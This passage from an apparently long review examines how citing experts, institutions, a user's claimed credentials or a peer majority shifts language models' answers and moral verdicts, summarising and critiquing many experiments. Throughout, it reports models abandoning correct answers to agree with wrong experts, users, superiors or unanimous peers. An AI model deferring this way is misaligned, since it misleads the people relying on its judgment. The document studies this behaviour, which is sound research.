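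In separate conversations, the experimenter should also ask whether the conclusion follows and whether each premise is true, because a verdict on the nurse alone would not show how the form had led a model to the wrong answer. If numbering made models more likely to answer that the conclusion of the argument about freedom follows from true premises, they would be treating the layout as proof. To test whether valid steps make a false premise more convincing, the experimenter could present "It is never wrong to take better-paid work" on its own, in the valid argument, and in an argument of the same length whose conclusion doesn't follow. The valid steps would have this effect if a model rated the premise true more often in the valid argument than in the other two settings.

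The experiment should also include a good argument, such as one based on the colleague having found someone else in time. If numbering made the good argument more persuasive and the bad ones less so, the layout would be helping models check the reasoning.

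## How far does citing an expert or institution change a model's verdict?

A defender of the nurse who has run out of arguments can still borrow someone else's authority. There are at least four ways to do this, shown here with invented examples:

| Authority cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare label | An expert in medical ethics thinks the nurse did nothing wrong. |
| Named person | John Stuart Mill would have said that the nurse did nothing wrong. |
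| Institution | The hospital's ethics committee found that the nurse did nothing wrong. |
| Citation | According to a 2019 article by Hall and others in a nursing journal, the nurse did nothing wrong. |

A bare label such as "an expert" indicates only that the source is supposed to know the subject. A famous name also brings in whatever the model has learned about that person, including views that may conflict with the claim. An institution has a reputation and usually speaks for several people. A citation implies that a text supporting the claim exists, so a reader could look it up. A model might trust one of these forms and ignore another, so each has to be tested separately.

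### Nine experts and nine chatbots

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) provides the best evidence on bare labels that includes moral questions. Bajaj and Tiganj gave Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets: ETHICS; BoolQ, which includes a passage with each question; and StrategyQA, which requires combining several facts.

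Each question ended with a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." The line cited one, three, five or nine sources, who were experts, friends or other language models. The sources always agreed and never gave reasons. A random draw decided whether they were right on each question, so experts were no more accurate than friends or models. The table covers the cases in which all nine sources were wrong.

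| Model gave the sources' wrong answer (%) | Nine experts | Nine other models | Difference (points) | Errors with no sources, by model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 10 to 12 |
| StrategyQA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 4 to 11 |
| ETHICS | 63.9 | 38.7 | 25.2 | 13 to 38 |

The 63.9% figure overstates how often experts changed an answer. On a yes-or-no question, any wrong answer matches a wrong source, even if the model ignored the source. The weakest model on ETHICS got 38% of the items wrong without any sources, so it would have agreed with wrong experts on about 38% of items just by making its usual mistakes.

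The 25-point difference is a cleaner measure because those mistakes raise both percentages about equally and cancel out in the subtraction. Each percentage is based on roughly 600 answers, so the difference has a 95% interval of about 20 to 31 points if the answers are independent. The effect on answers that were right at first is probably larger. If a quarter of the answers were wrong from the start and stayed wrong under both labels, the whole difference would come from the other three-quarters, and among those it would be about 34 points.

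Nine friends had about the same influence as nine models, to within 2 points, so the gap between experts and models looks more like extra trust in experts than distrust of chatbots. Influence grew with the number of sources, so nine experts provide a majority cue as well as an authority cue. Comparing nine experts with nine models keeps the number fixed and varies only the label. On a moral question, though, "domain experts" could mean philosophers, lawyers or people who have handled many such disputes.

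For Llama on BoolQ, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the probability of each answer before and after adding the line about sources. Citing nine experts for the wrong answer multiplied its odds by nearly 3,000 on average, compared with about 40 for citing nine models. Llama often kept its original answer anyway, because it had initially given that answer a probability close to 1.

### When an expert and a model disagree

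In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. Among the ETHICS answers that changed, 81.3% moved towards the human's answer when the human was an expert, compared with 27.9% when the human was a friend.

These percentages don't show how often answers changed. Bajaj and Tiganj ran each question twice, swapping who was right, so the human contradicted the model's original answer in exactly half of the trials. The rates below combine that share with the number of changed answers.

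| ETHICS answers that changed (%) | Human contradicts the model's answer, other model supports it | Other model contradicts it, human supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Human is an expert | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Human is a friend | 5.3 | 13.8 |

A lone expert changed about one answer in five when another model took the opposite side. Experts also helped models keep their answers. A contradicting model changed the answer 4.8% of the time when an expert defended it and 13.8% of the time when a friend did. The human's answer comes first in the published example, which might favour one side but can't explain the difference between experts and friends.

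### The same argument from a specialist

Bajaj and Tiganj's sources gave only an answer. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, also tested what a label adds when the source gives an argument. Their questions concerned medicine, science and contracts, and each came with an excerpt meant to settle it. After the model answered, a source argued for the opposite answer. The source was described either as another AI assistant or as another AI assistant specialised in the field. In the strictest comparison, both versions of the source gave the same two-sentence argument, and the prompts differed only in the description of the source.

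The specialist label raised the share of reversed answers by 4.8 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It raised the share by 1.2 to 2.4 points for four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, with a pooled increase of 2.0 points (95% interval 0.7 to 3.3).

These effects are much smaller than Bajaj and Tiganj's. The excerpts probably aren't the main reason, because BoolQ also supplies a passage and the difference there was still 20.5 points. Tang and Lin used one source instead of nine, and their specialist was another AI system instead of a human. They also tested different models. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

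More reversals need not mean lower accuracy. Suppose a model starts with a share *a* of its answers right, then reverses a share *h* of the right answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*

so accuracy rises only if *b* ÷ *h* is greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). A model that is right 90% of the time has to reverse wrong answers more than nine times as often as right ones. In one analysis of the identical-argument test, GPT-4o-mini started at 91.8% and reversed 70.0% of its wrong answers but also 27.7% of its right ones, so it lost 19.7 points.

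The label accounted for only 4.9 points of that loss, and most of it came from the disagreement and the argument. By design, the specialist always opposed the model's first answer, which was right 92% of the time, so the specialist was wrong 92% of the time. A competent specialist would mostly agree with such a model and object mainly to its mistakes.

The models responded to information about a source's reliability. In a separate test without arguments, adding "but they may be wrong" to the description of the specialist cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversals from 7.8% to 1.4%. A stated track record raised reversals in all five models tested, though the increase was statistically significant in only two.

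### Professors, students and physicians

If a model uses a person's rank as a guide to accuracy, a professor should persuade it more than a school pupil. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested this on 11 freely downloadable models of up to 32 billion parameters. They added one line to multiple-choice questions in maths, law and medicine, such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B." Each field had four ranks of endorser, and each endorser backed the right answer in one run and a wrong one in another.

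The damage from a wrong endorsement generally grew with rank. The table shows three models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Change in accuracy after a wrong endorsement (points) | First-year student | Third-year student | Chief resident | Board-certified physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | −1.9 | −3.3 | −9.3 | −35.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +2.4 | −0.6 | −3.8 | −22.5 |
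| Qwen2.5 14B | +18.1 | +15.2 | +9.4 | −6.3 |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 54.3% to 18.7% when the physician endorsed a wrong answer and rose to 92.4% when the physician endorsed the right one. But when a first-year student endorsed the right answer, its accuracy fell by 12.7 points. Both Gemma models also became less accurate, so these models may count a beginner's opinion against an answer.

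Qwen's gains from wrong endorsements suggest that comparisons with the baseline can be misleading. A student's wrong answer gives the model no useful information, so the extra line must have changed something else, perhaps how the model interpreted the request for an answer. Comparing ranks with one another avoids this problem, as does comparing experts with other models in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment. Qwen scored 24 points lower when the wrong endorsement came from a physician than when it came from a first-year student.

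The added effect of a higher rank doesn't match the added knowledge very well. A chief resident is a qualified doctor near the end of specialist training and knows far more than a first-year student. Yet DeepSeek-R1 lost only 7 more points when the endorser changed from the student to the resident, and 26 more when it changed from the resident to a physician. The models may be responding to the familiar title "physician" more than to expertise. A higher rank also didn't always have a larger effect. On legal questions, Gemma 3 12B lost 25 points when a third-year student endorsed a wrong answer and 22 when a law clerk did.

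High-ranking endorsers also made some models more certain of their mistakes. Mammen and colleagues measured certainty by entropy, which falls as a model concentrates its probability on one option. DeepSeek-R1's entropy on MedQA rose by 0.11 to 0.13 after wrong endorsements from the three lower ranks but fell by 0.26 after the physician's. These averages appear to include answers that stayed right, but accuracy was below 19%, so most answers were wrong. Qwen2.5 14B didn't follow this pattern in maths, where it became slightly more certain after a high-school student's wrong endorsement than after a professor's.

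Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models remain susceptible to endorsements. However, they read each answer directly from the probabilities of the options, so the models couldn't write out their reasoning first, and some scored close to chance in maths even without an endorsement. The result doesn't show how the same models would respond after thinking a question through.

Mammen and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect by changing the models' internal activations. They collected about 30 questions per field and wrote each correct answer in both a professor's style and a high-school student's, with neither version labelled. They subtracted the average activations for the student's style from those for the professor's, then removed the resulting vector from a model's activations while it read a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer. Accuracy on a second set of medical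 questions rose back towards its original level. Adding the vector made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive.

This suggests that an expert's way of writing and an expert's title have related effects inside the model. But the professor's and student's styles differ in more than authority. In one published pair, the professor describes gene editing as making precise breaks in DNA, while the student compares it to find-and-replace in a Word document. The vector may therefore capture precision or formality. Mammen and colleagues also don't report whether removing it makes the models ignore physicians who are right, which would be a serious drawback.

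### Citations and prestigious journals

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces AuthorityBench, a benchmark of 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine for studying citations. It pairs both true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, and also includes the claims with no citation. Seven models responded to the claims, three to the full set and four to a sample of 15,000 prompts.

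The outcome was the *hallucination rate*, the share of responses that a judge model, Qwen3-8B, marked as hallucinated after seeing the correct label. It isn't a flip rate or a persuasion rate, because it doesn't measure whether the tested model held a different view before it saw the citation.

Adding a fabricated citation to *true* claims raised the hallucination rate by 3 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Khurana and colleagues describe this as models denying correct facts under pressure from authority. But a model that deferred to the citation would have accepted the true claim and made fewer errors.

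The result fits better with models treating the citations as a reason to reject the claims. Half of the citations came from a different field from the claim, and a model that detected the mismatch might reject both. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, had a hallucination rate of 7.0% on legal claims with legal citations and 35.7% on legal claims with citations from other fields. The judge may also have marked down some responses for repeating an invented source, since it could not check whether sources existed.

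False claims are a better test of deference, because a model that accepts the citation makes an error. Fabricated citations raised the hallucination rate on false claims in only three models, by up to 4.6 points. They lowered it by 6.5 to 13.9 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and made no clear difference in DeepSeek.

Khurana and colleagues report that every model did worst when a true claim carried a fabricated citation, but in their figures two of the seven models did worse on false claims with no citation. Gemma 3 4B's rate was 24.1% in the first condition and 42.2% in the second, and DeepSeek's was 16.3% and 19.4%.

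An invented article had about the same effect whether it was attributed to a leading journal or an obscure one. Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 publication venues into four tiers, and each model's rates differed by at most 3.7 points between tiers, with no steady rise or fall. However, the comparison appears to combine true and false claims. If a famous journal made models more willing to believe a claim, it would reduce errors on true claims and increase them on false ones, and the two effects could cancel out. Separate figures for each kind of claim would show whether this happened.

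The position of the citation mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source was usually the most disruptive format, and giving only an author and year was usually the least disruptive.

### Institutions

Models may still distinguish between broad kinds of institution. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts from different sources. The models generally preferred information from governments over newspapers, and from either of these over private individuals or social media users. Their preference for attributed over unattributed information weakened when the researchers removed references to sources from the instructions, so the original wording may have made models pay more attention to sources than usual. The study compared sources of factual information, and being good at collecting facts doesn't obviously make an institution better at judging a broken promise.

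A source's identity can also reduce agreement. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) recounts a 2025 study by Germani and Spitale in which four AI systems agreed less with policy statements when the statements were attributed to "a person from China". In one case, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%. The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government. It apparently used the label to predict the speaker's views, then rejected the statement because it didn't fit the prediction.

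Citing an authority doesn't always raise a judge model's rating of an answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), crediting an answer to named peers lowered judges' average ratings by 0.07 to 0.15 points, and adding authority labels lowered them by a further 0.03 to 0.04. In earlier tests, invented books and quotations changed many judges' verdicts, so the effect depends on how the source appears. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels biased people's judgments of fallacies more than models'.

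### Respected leaders and named philosophers

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports separate results for appeals to respected leaders. One model spent ten rounds trying to change another's position, using one of five techniques. For "elite cues", it was told to invoke leaders or high-status people whom the other model probably respects. In a comparison condition, two models debated freely.

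| Changed its stated position (%) | Free debate | Facts and data | Respected leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 42.2 |

Appeals to leaders did better than free debate against GPT-5, worse against Claude, and about the same against the other two. Each figure comes from roughly 180 conversations, which gives a percentage near 50 a margin of error of about 7 points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

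The figures combine 30 moral dilemmas with 30 safety queries, requests that one model accepted and the other refused. Geng and colleagues attribute Claude's resistance partly to its refusals on the safety queries, so its 15.1% may be a poor guide to how it responds to moral dilemmas. The persuading model also chose which leaders to mention and wrote the rest of the message. The study didn't test the same argument without the leaders, so we can't tell from the 64.4% how much their names added.

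*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) includes the closest test with named philosophers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B first reasoned through moral scenarios, then received one of three kinds of challenge. The authority challenge cited Peter Singer, Martha Nussbaum, Derek Parfit and a panel from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford. The models reported a changed judgment in 39 of 40 cases (97.5%) after this challenge, compared with 60% after an argument from consequences and about 78% after an emotional appeal.

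Those 39 changes are weak evidence that the names persuaded the models. The prompt asked the models to revise their judgment, and Huang and colleagues counted a modified position as a change even if the verdict stayed the same. A model that added a qualification to please the user would count as persuaded. The challenge also cited both philosophers and famous universities, and the study appears not to have tested the same argument and request without the names. The experiment therefore can't separate the philosophers' influence from that of the universities or the request to revise.

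A proper test would also have to account for whether the argument fits the philosopher it is credited to. Immanuel Kant famously condemned false promises, so a model might doubt that he would excuse the nurse, much as the model in Germani and Spitale's study rejected a Chinese speaker's support for Taiwan. Crediting the argument to philosophers with different known views, and to an invented philosopher, would help separate the effect of fame from the effect of a plausible attribution. It would not settle whether deferring to any of them is a mistake.

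No published experiment appears to have tested whether models respond differently to the same moral argument when it is credited to a religious body or an ethics committee rather than an unnamed source. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) comes close. It varies whether an individual, a medical team or a committee makes the final decision in a set of medical dilemmas. Models were less likely to choose steps that favoured patients' autonomy or welfare when a committee was in charge. But the committee gave no opinion on what to do, so the result can't show whether its opinion would have changed a model's verdict.

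## Does it matter what credentials the user claims?

In most of these experiments, the prompt reported the opinions of experts other than the user. A user can also claim to be the expert, as in "I'm an ethicist, and the nurse did nothing wrong." A model can't verify this in an ordinary chat, so it has only the word of someone who is trying to win the argument. It often can't verify "an ethicist told me" either, but that ethicist could at least have a name and publications to look up.

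An unverified credential is weaker evidence than a verified one, but it is still evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors answer a kind of medical question correctly 90% of the time and other people 50% of the time. If only half of the users who claim to be doctors are doctors, users who make the claim will be right 70% of the time. The unverified claim then adds 20 points of reliability, compared with 40 for a verified one.

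A claimed credential also gives the model information about the user. A model might reasonably use more technical language with an ethicist, or assume that an ethicist is asking about a finer point than a layperson would. If its verdict also changes, it may have deferred to the ethicist or interpreted the question differently.

### Beginners and experts

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how users' claims of expertise affected seven models of roughly seven billion parameters each, using MMLU questions. The user always endorsed a wrong answer. When the user said only "I believe the right answer is B", the models gave the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes questions they would have got wrong anyway.

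In other runs, the user first described their skill level as beginner, intermediate or advanced. A beginner might be "a Novice in High-school Statistics" who had just started exploring the topic, and an advanced user "an Expert in Abstract Algebra" with a deep understanding of the field. Another set of prompts described a third person in the same terms and reported what "they" believed.

| Agreement with the wrong answer (%) | "I", beginner | "I", advanced | "They", beginner | "They", advanced |
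|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 61.9 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9 | 77.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3 | 58.5 | 45.8 | 47.9 |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0 | 64.3 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 70.6 |

Six of the seven models agreed with self-described experts no more often than with self-described beginners. Pythia agreed with experts 7 points more often, although the paper gives 4.4 points as the largest effect in any model. Seo and colleagues also found that a user's claimed expertise made little difference on factual questions.

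Wang and colleagues then looked for the user's level of expertise in the models' internal activations. In Llama's last layer, the average activations for beginners and advanced users pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. The average for users who gave an opinion without describing themselves pointed the opposite way, with similarities of −0.96 to −1.00. They conclude that the models don't represent expertise internally.

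The similarities only weakly support that conclusion. Values so close to −1 suggest that the activations were measured relative to the average of all four groups. Three groups had an introductory sentence and the fourth did not, so the activations for those three would point away from the fourth's and look alike even if the model distinguished between them. A better test would be to train a simple classifier to tell beginners from experts using the activations alone.

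### Three explanations for the missing effect

Mammen and colleagues found large effects of rank, with physicians doing far more damage than students when they endorsed wrong answers. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found the same pattern in three models. On medical questions that the models had answered correctly, a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer cut accuracy to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 29% for Qwen3 8B and 34% for Gemma 2 9B. The damage shrank with each step down in rank. (They also traced the effect to particular layers of the models.)

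Joswin and colleagues offer three reasons why *When Truth Is Overridden* found so little:

- **Standing.** Its labels described skill, such as being able to work independently on common tasks. They didn't carry the institutional standing of a title like "board-certified physician".
- **Subject.** It paired the labels with questions at random, so a junior in machine learning might answer a question about biology.
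- **Grammatical person.** Its users described themselves, and a model may discount such a claim because anyone can make it.

Only the effect of grammatical person has been tested separately. When the labels described someone else, the advanced label raised agreement by 6 to 11 points in the four models trained to follow instructions (the first four in the table above). The labels were the same as in the first-person version and were assigned the same way. A description of skill can therefore matter without an institutional title, at least when it describes someone other than the user.

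Models seem to discount credentials that users claim for themselves, but they don't discount the users' opinions. All seven models agreed more often with a user who claimed to be a beginner than with an expert described in the third person. Llama, for example, agreed with the beginner 48.7% of the time and with the expert 35.3%. The models may favor an opinion because it is the user's, in which case the user's skill would matter little.

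The experiment by Joswin and colleagues can't show how much standing or subject contributes, because it differed from the earlier one in all three respects at once. It also put the endorsement after the question instead of before it and used a different exam. To isolate standing, an experimenter could compare "I'm a board-certified physician" with "I know a great deal about medicine" on the same medical questions.

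The complaint about mismatched subjects may be incorrect. According to the instructions for building the labels, each label named "the MMLU subject", which could mean the subject of the question being asked. A mismatch could still matter, since some models made more errors on legal claims when the citation came from another field.

### "I'm a domain expert"

Some outside sources seem to sway newer models much more than self-described experts do. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave eight models the same wrong answers to trivia questions, citing either an outside source ("According to the verified source, the answer is X") or the user's own expertise ("I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is X").

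| Rise in wrong answers (points) | Verified source | Self-described expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78.1 | 15.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The gap was smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 responded similarly to both messages. But the messages differ in certainty as well as in who is speaking, since "verified" implies that somebody has checked the answer and "pretty sure" leaves room for doubt. No version had the user give the same opinion without claiming expertise, so the results don't show what the words "domain expert" added.

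Kumar and Chopra matched the messages more closely in a later test on three models. The prompt identified the speaker as either "a verified expert source" or "the user", then quoted the same claim in both cases. The expert source still had more influence, by 20 to 50 percentage points on a measure based on the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. The prompt gave the user no credential, so the test measures the combined effect of being an expert, being verified and being someone other than the user.

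### A superior, a peer and a client

The speaker's role can also matter because some people have a stake in the answer. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested this in a simulated audit. A model played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated how much a fictional manufacturer should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills. In one case, the manufacturer's managers had set aside $850,000, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million. In half the trials, the model also saw three documents supporting the managers' explanation.

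The model was then told that someone considered its estimate too high or too low, and that "no further information or documents" were available. The person disagreeing was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow senior associate, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). The model was also shown its first answer, which may have made it more likely to keep that answer.

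The study covered eight models in twelve settings, some with reasoning on and others with it off, and included 9,050 trials of this second step. The table gives the average change in the estimate as a percentage of the gap between the managers' figure and the audit team's. In the case above, a change of −20 would lower the estimate by $220,000. Each average is based on 36 trials.

| Change after "too high" / "too low" | Partner | Peer | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
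|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 / +8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol (low reasoning effort) | 0 / +14 | 0 / +11 | 0 / +12 | 0 / +3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 / +10 | −4 / +5 | −1 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 / +30 | −1 / 0 | −2 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 / +30 | −14 / +13 | −20 / +17 | −12 / +4 |
| Gemma 4 31B (no reasoning) | −52 / +39 | −17 / +29 | −45 / +43 | 0 / +2 |
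| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning) | −59 / +77 | −18 / +50 | −57 / +59 | +3 / +71 |

(The table leaves out Qwen3.8, whose estimates changed a lot even after a neutral request to confirm them.)

When the GPT-6 models and Opus changed their estimates, they almost always raised them, which was the more cautious direction. Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma changed theirs in both directions. The increases in GPT-6 are more worrying than their size suggests. Without the documents, these models started at the audit team's figure and seldom went above it. Most of the increases must therefore have come from trials in which the documents had persuaded the model to lower its estimate, and a colleague's unexplained disagreement then undid some of that effect.

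Rank mattered most for Sonnet, which followed the partner in most trials and almost never followed the peer. Since both challengers worked in the same field and the prompt described them both in the third person, this is better evidence than the MMLU dispute that standing has an effect. But the partner is also the associate's boss, so the model may have been obeying an order rather than deferring to greater knowledge.

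The outside reviewer had about as much influence as the peer, and usually more than the CFO. Wang infers that the models distinguish people with a stake in the outcome from people without one, whether or not they belong to the firm. The CFO's "too low" challenges fit this less well. A CFO who says the company should set aside more money is contradicting the managers' own figure and arguing for lower reported profits. A model that weighed motives should have found this unusually credible, yet most of the models ignored it. Gemma with reasoning was the main exception, raising its estimate in every trial. The models that ignored the CFO may instead be following the auditing rule that a client's opinion is not evidence.

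Some challenges also mentioned a possible promotion at the firm or a job with the client. With these hints, the models moved less towards the challenger's view than they did with an irrelevant remark of similar length, by an average of 5.8 percentage points of the gap. They were also far more likely to refer the matter to someone senior. The hints also praised the model's work, so for GPT-6, Opus and Sonnet the smaller movement could be a response to the praise.

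### Professions and moral ratings

Auditing has written standards for evidence, but most moral disputes don't. The closest test of how a user's profession affects a model's moral judgments is *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026), which covered 20 professions, including judge, physician, debt collector and casino pit boss. In each conversation, a user revealed their profession over four messages about their work, without expressing a moral view. The model then rated one act, such as killing, cheating or breaking the law, from 0 (not wrong at all) to 100 (deeply wrong).

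The user's profession changed how wrong both tested models rated certain acts. For breaking the law, the highest and lowest average ratings across professions were 36 points apart in GPT-4.1 mini and 22 points apart in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-4.1 mini was particularly lenient with community organisers and harsh with repossession agents and debt collectors. For some professions, it rated breaking the law as more wrong than killing. Gemini rated killing close to 100 for every profession.

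The user gave no opinion, so deference to one can't explain the difference in ratings. The models may have interpreted "breaking the law" differently, for example as a sit-in when the user organises communities and an illegal seizure when the user repossesses cars. If so, the difference could be reasonable. But each profession seems to have had only one script, so the topics it covered may have mattered more than the job itself. The study also had no baseline without a profession, because the models assumed one even when the opening messages were generic. We therefore can't tell whether the ratings were harsher than usual for debt collectors or more lenient than usual for community organisers.

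Fourie and colleagues say that answers about killing might reasonably differ for soldiers in combat and doctors with terminally ill patients, but they didn't test either case. Their physicians received a rating for killing in general, and none of their users was a soldier.

### Relevant facts or moral authority?

A profession can support a moral argument by making a factual claim more credible, or it can be offered as a reason to accept the verdict itself. These invented messages show the difference:

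| User | Offers a fact | Offers a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | "I work in palliative care. At this dose, morphine is very unlikely to shorten her life." | "I work in palliative care. Giving her the morphine isn't wrong." |
| Soldier | "I'm an infantry sergeant. At that distance at night, you can't tell a phone from a pistol." | "I'm an infantry sergeant. Shooting him was justified." |
| Ward manager | "I manage a hospital ward. We always have a nurse on call, so no patient went without care." | "I manage a hospital ward. The nurse who broke her promise did nothing wrong." |

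The facts in the middle column would matter whoever stated them, and a speaker with that job is more likely to know them. A model that doubts the credential can still answer conditionally, saying that giving the dose is easier to defend if it is safe. The verdicts don't include a reason the model can examine. They may still be evidence that one exists, since a doctor who says only that the morphine isn't wrong may know something about the dose that the description leaves out.

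An experiment on moral authority would therefore have to include all the relevant facts in the description of the case. The user could then give the same verdict while claiming to be a doctor, claiming to be an engineer, or naming no job. If claiming to be a doctor changed more of the model's answers, whichever verdict the user gave, the model would be giving the profession moral weight. Another version, in which the user claims to be a doctor but gives no opinion, would measure how much of the change came from mentioning the job alone.

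## Does a claimed majority change a model's moral judgment?

A user might tell a model that most people think the nurse did nothing wrong, which is one person's report of what others think. In a group discussion, the model might instead read the separate opinions of three colleagues who each excuse her. If the colleagues also give reasons, the model may change its verdict because of their arguments rather than their number.

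When judge models chose between two answers, a false claim about which one the majority favored changed many verdicts. Verdicts on people's conduct seem to move less. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, one sentence saying that other people blamed the narrator shifted verdicts by 4.3 percentage points. Most other experiments show the model its peers' answers, a design from psychology.

### Asch's experiment and two kinds of conformity

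In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch sat one volunteer in a row with seven actors and asked everyone which of three lines matched another line in length. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how Asch ran 18 of these tests and recorded how often the volunteer repeated the actors' unanimous wrong answer. Three actors were enough for the full effect. Volunteers who never gave in still often justified their disagreement without being asked. A single ally who gave the right answer weakened the pressure considerably.

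Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard later distinguished two reasons for going along with a group. In *informational conformity*, a person treats other people's answers as evidence. In *normative conformity*, a person goes along to be accepted or to avoid conflict, and may still privately disagree. A nurse at a ward meeting might excuse her colleague because the others seem to know more about the case, or because she doesn't want to be the only one who objects.

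Who the others are can help show whether people conform because they treat others' answers as information or because of social pressure. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts a 1990 version of Asch's line-comparison experiment in which public conformity was 58% when the pressure came from the participants' own group and 8% when it came from another group. Outsiders can compare lines just as well, so information alone doesn't easily explain the gap.

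It is unclear whether the distinction applies to language models. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) argues that social pressure has no meaningful counterpart in them. It still finds that models conform more as the number of reported participants rises to five, with little change between five and ten.

### Six peers who give only answers

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and language. Six other "players" state their answers without giving reasons, and the model answers last. The table shows six of the models they tested.

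| Accuracy (%) | Alone | Six right peers | Six wrong peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 84.9 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 69.1 | 85.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.9 | 99.3 | 2.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 65.6 | 70.1 | 63.4 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 64.1 | 45.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 74.1 | 75.1 | 71.6 |

Qwen2-7B copied its peers' answers almost every time. Llama3.1-70B answered correctly more often when its peers were wrong than when they were right, so their unanimity may have made it more likely to choose a different answer.

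Weng and colleagues also report a *conformity rate*, the share of the questions a model answered correctly alone that it then answered wrongly with the group. With six wrong peers, Llama3-70B's rate was 14.7%, which by itself would have lowered its accuracy by nearly 10 points. Its accuracy fell by only 2.2 points, so it must also have switched from a wrong answer to the right one on about 7% of all questions. Conformity can't explain those corrections, because every peer was wrong, so some of the 14.7% is probably random variation too.

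Two other conditions added a scripted history of five earlier questions. In the "Trust" condition, the peers had answered those questions correctly but got the final one wrong, and in the "Doubt" condition they did the reverse. Weng and colleagues report that Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six peers to three, and conclude that larger majorities produce more conformity.

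These figures come from the Doubt condition, so they don't support that conclusion. The majority was right on the final question, so a model that gave up its correct answer was moving away from the group. The rate measures distrust of peers with a bad record. In the published example, the model's own scripted answers also differ from the peers' every time, so it may have continued that pattern. And three peers weren't a majority, because the other three gave a different answer.

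The Trust condition is a better test of conformity. GPT-4o's conformity rate rose from 17.3% to 37.9% as the number of wrong peers grew from three to six. A lone dissenter didn't always reduce conformity. Llama3.1-405B's rate rose from 15.3% to 29.7% when one of the six peers gave the right answer. This dissenter had been wrong on the earlier questions, which may have discredited the right answer, whereas Asch's volunteers had no reason to distrust their ally. Without earlier questions, the size of the majority hardly affected Llama3-70B but had a large effect on Qwen2-72B.

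Few of the questions are moral. The closest to moral questions are 160 about causation, some of them based on stories with a moral element. GPT-4o answered 93.1% of these correctly when its peers were right and 29.4% when they were wrong, a much larger gap than on the whole benchmark. But these questions ask how a *typical person* would answer, so the answers of six people are directly relevant evidence.

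### Seventy-eight moral dilemmas

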